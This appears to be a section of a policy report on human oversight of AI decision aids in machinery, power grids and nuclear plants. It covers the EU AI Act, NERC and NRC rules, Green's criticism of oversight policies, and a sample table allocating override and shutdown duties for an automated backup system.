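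A tool like GridOptions is hard to classify, because finding a better way to route power looks like optimisation, but a bad plan could overload a line. The draft guidelines came out before the amended definition became law, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that even the final version will not be binding. A company with a borderline tool would do better to assume that the duties apply than to rely on an example in a draft.

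### Machines on a production line

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* sets safety requirements for new machinery. Most machines need an emergency stop that is available at all times. If a machine's control system can change its own behaviour by learning, people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe, and the machine must not go beyond its defined task and space. Manufacturers must also reduce stress on the operator, for instance by avoiding designs in which the machine sets the pace of work or the operator has to concentrate on monitoring for long periods. This is the closest the regulation comes to protecting operators' time to think, but it doesn't specify how much time they must have.

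Until July 2026, AI in machinery was due to fall under both this regulation and the full AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* ended the overlap. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the Commission must now write the Act's high-risk requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These include the design requirements, such as human oversight, but not Article 26. Manufacturers will therefore have to build machines that people can oversee, but the AI Act will not require factories to give those people the training and authority to do so unless the system is also high-risk for another reason, such as allocating work based on workers' behaviour. Factories will still have general duties under workplace safety law.

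### Grids, reactors and operational technology

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory standards for the US grid. Its standard TOP-001 requires the company that operates a transmission network to keep it reliable, either by acting directly or by giving instructions. Other companies on the network must obey unless the instruction is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. NERC defines such an instruction as a command by operating personnel and excludes discussion of possible options. An AI suggestion is therefore not binding until a NERC-certified person issues it as a command.

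Most of the time limits NERC sets concern the grid. Operators must make sure that someone assesses its condition at least every 30 minutes, and they have at most 30 minutes to correct the most dangerous kinds of overload. These rules limit how long a danger may last but do not guarantee operators a minimum time to check advice. The nearest thing to a time test is in the emergency standard EOP-011, which requires plans for operators to disconnect customers by hand to be quick enough to deal with the emergency.

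Nuclear rules go further. Under the American regulation 10 CFR 50.54, only licensed operators may handle a reactor's controls. In an emergency, a plant may break the conditions of its licence if that is immediately necessary to protect the public and a licensed senior operator approves. This gives a named person authority when the written rules do not fit. However, the regulation is about people, so it has never stopped automatic equipment from moving control rods, and it does not settle how much an AI system may do. The NRC has been rewriting many of its rules under a 2025 executive order, so a plant should check the current text.

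When a safety case depends on an operator's manual action, NRC reviewers check that the time available exceeds the time required by a margin. This is the best existing model for judging AI suggestions, although the NRC did not write it for them. In 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada published joint considerations on AI. They weigh the consequences of a failure together with how independently the AI acts, and expect developers to consider human factors from the start, but they do not set a minimum time for a person to check an AI system's recommendation.

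In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies led by those of the United States and Australia published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to keep people responsible for safety decisions, to have a way of running the plant if the AI fails, and to watch for loss of skill. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. The advice is sound but voluntary, and a company could follow all of it without measuring how long its operators take to respond.

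### Twelve seconds of oversight

The fast version of the methanol tank gives the operator 12 seconds to start the backup nitrogen supply. If the AI Act covered the software that recommends this step, some of Article 14's requirements could be met long before the fault. Training could teach the operator where the software tends to fail and warn about overreliance. During the 12 seconds, the operator could read and understand "switch to backup", then disregard it by doing nothing, or press a stop button.

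A company could argue that this satisfies every item on the list, even though the operator has no time to check whether the suggestion is right and stopping the software would not stop the pressure from falling. The "safe state" in Article 14 refers to the AI system, so the software could halt safely and the tank could still collapse.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a stricter test by Sterz and colleagues, in which overseers are effective only if they have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise the risk, control their own actions and have the right motivation. The operator at the tank has a button and wants to save the plant, but does not know enough to recognise the risk. Whether the operator can meet these conditions depends on time, which the test does not list separately.

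Article 14 can also be read more strictly. It requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", with measures that match the risk and context of use. A court could decide that nobody can effectively oversee a decision in 12 seconds. Until a court rules on this, companies can't be sure which reading courts will adopt.

The most honest way to comply would be to move oversight to a time when people can exercise it. Engineers and operators could agree in advance to the automatic backup start suggested earlier. The operator could turn this function off during maintenance on the flow sensor, and could reverse an unnecessary switch to the backup a few minutes later. Article 14 mentions reversing the output, so this arrangement fits its wording better than a veto that nobody has time to use.

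A better sensor could also make the original arrangement workable. In the fast case, monitoring the nitrogen flow gives the operator as much as 42 more seconds, for a total of 54. If checking takes 40 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 10, as in the earlier veto example, those 42 seconds raise the share of operators who finish checking in time from 0.3 to 92 percent. A provider that could have added the sensor but did not would find it hard to blame an operator for not checking.

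### Green's criticism

The policy scholar Ben Green thinks that oversight rules can do harm. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and made two objections. The first is that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, because they follow wrong advice and override correct advice. The second is that when oversight does not work but everyone believes it does, the rule makes a flawed system look acceptable. Agencies can then buy software they would otherwise have had to reject, and when it fails, they and its suppliers can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

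The life-support experiments give the first objection some support, since many participants followed a wrong diagnosis despite instructions to check. Workshops by Faas and colleagues show how easily oversight can become a formality. The researchers told participants that university rules required a human to check an AI system's marking, and gave them 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to look at every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

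Defenders of the AI Act can answer that it does not let oversight replace a good system. High-risk systems must also meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and risk management, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain despite those requirements. This is a fair answer to the claim that the law excuses bad software, but it is less convincing against the claim that oversight fails, because Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

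Another answer is that Green wrote about government decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where nobody may learn whether a different decision would have been better. Engineers can usually establish what was wrong with a valve. They can also repeat a fault in a simulator with many operators to find out whether a plant's oversight works. Oversight rules can also help workers, since an operator who lacks training or the right to override could point to Article 26 and ask for them.

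Green would keep people in decisions but require an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, then let the public review the case. A plant could adopt the justification and evidence requirements now. If operators catch wrong advice about a certain fault 20 percent of the time, the site should not list them as a safeguard against it, whatever the law allows.

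### What a site should write down

A written allocation of duties should cover each action that the software can recommend or carry out. Participants in the workshops by Faas and colleagues asked for exactly this kind of clarity about their role and responsibilities. For the methanol tank, it might look like this:

| Question | Entry for starting the backup nitrogen |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | The software starts the backup when nitrogen stops flowing, because 12 seconds is too short for a check |
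| Who may override it? | The operator on shift, at any time, without a password or anyone's approval |
| Who may switch the function off? | The operator or the shift supervisor, immediately |
| Who may switch it back on? | The shift supervisor, after an engineer has checked the flow sensor |
| Who answers for the automatic action? | The plant manager who approved it |
| Who is protected? | Anyone who overrides the software in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong |
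| What is logged? | Sensor readings, the software's version and action, what the screen showed, every override, and the time the operator had |

The tool should be easier to switch off than to switch back on. If operators can run the plant without it, switching it off needlessly loses them some convenience, while restarting it too soon can bring back the fault that made someone distrust it. The document should also list the faults that the tool can diagnose. Lee (2026), in *Human System Interface Design Considerations for Adding an Operator Support System*, recommends defining this range of faults for nuclear control rooms, and the plant conditions in which it applies. Outside that range, nobody should expect operators to follow the tool or to explain why they did not.

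Protecting operators who refuse advice has a precedent on the power grid. After the August 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, the two governments' task force recommended shielding operators from liability and retaliation if they disconnect customers under approved guidelines. An operator who fears a lawsuit may wait too long to disconnect them. EU workplace law gives narrower protection. Under Directive 89/391, workers who face serious and imminent danger and cannot reach their superior may take appropriate steps, and must not be put at a disadvantage for doing so unless they were careless or negligent.

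A site can go further than the law by promising not to discipline anyone who rejects a suggestion in good faith, and by leaving rejections out of performance reviews. The promise should also cover operators who accept a wrong suggestion they had no time to check, or they will still take the blame that Elish describes. It should not cover someone who disables an alarm to sleep. An internal document does not bind a prosecutor or a court, but one that records the response window and the measured checking time would be strong evidence for the operator.

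Article 26 requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short for an accident investigation. The Longford commission reported nine months after the explosion, and the court case took until 2001. A site should preserve all records as soon as an incident happens. It should also record decisions made away from the control room, because investigators will otherwise have a complete record of the operator's clicks but almost nothing about the managers' choices. These records should include who approved the software's limits, who cut the number of operators on a shift, and what happened when an operator complained that there was too little time.

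The manager who answers for the tool should sign the document. Operators should use the simulator to try out every entry in the document, including the off switch. If the site changes the software, the line speed or the number of people on shift, it should measure the times again before the manager signs a new version.
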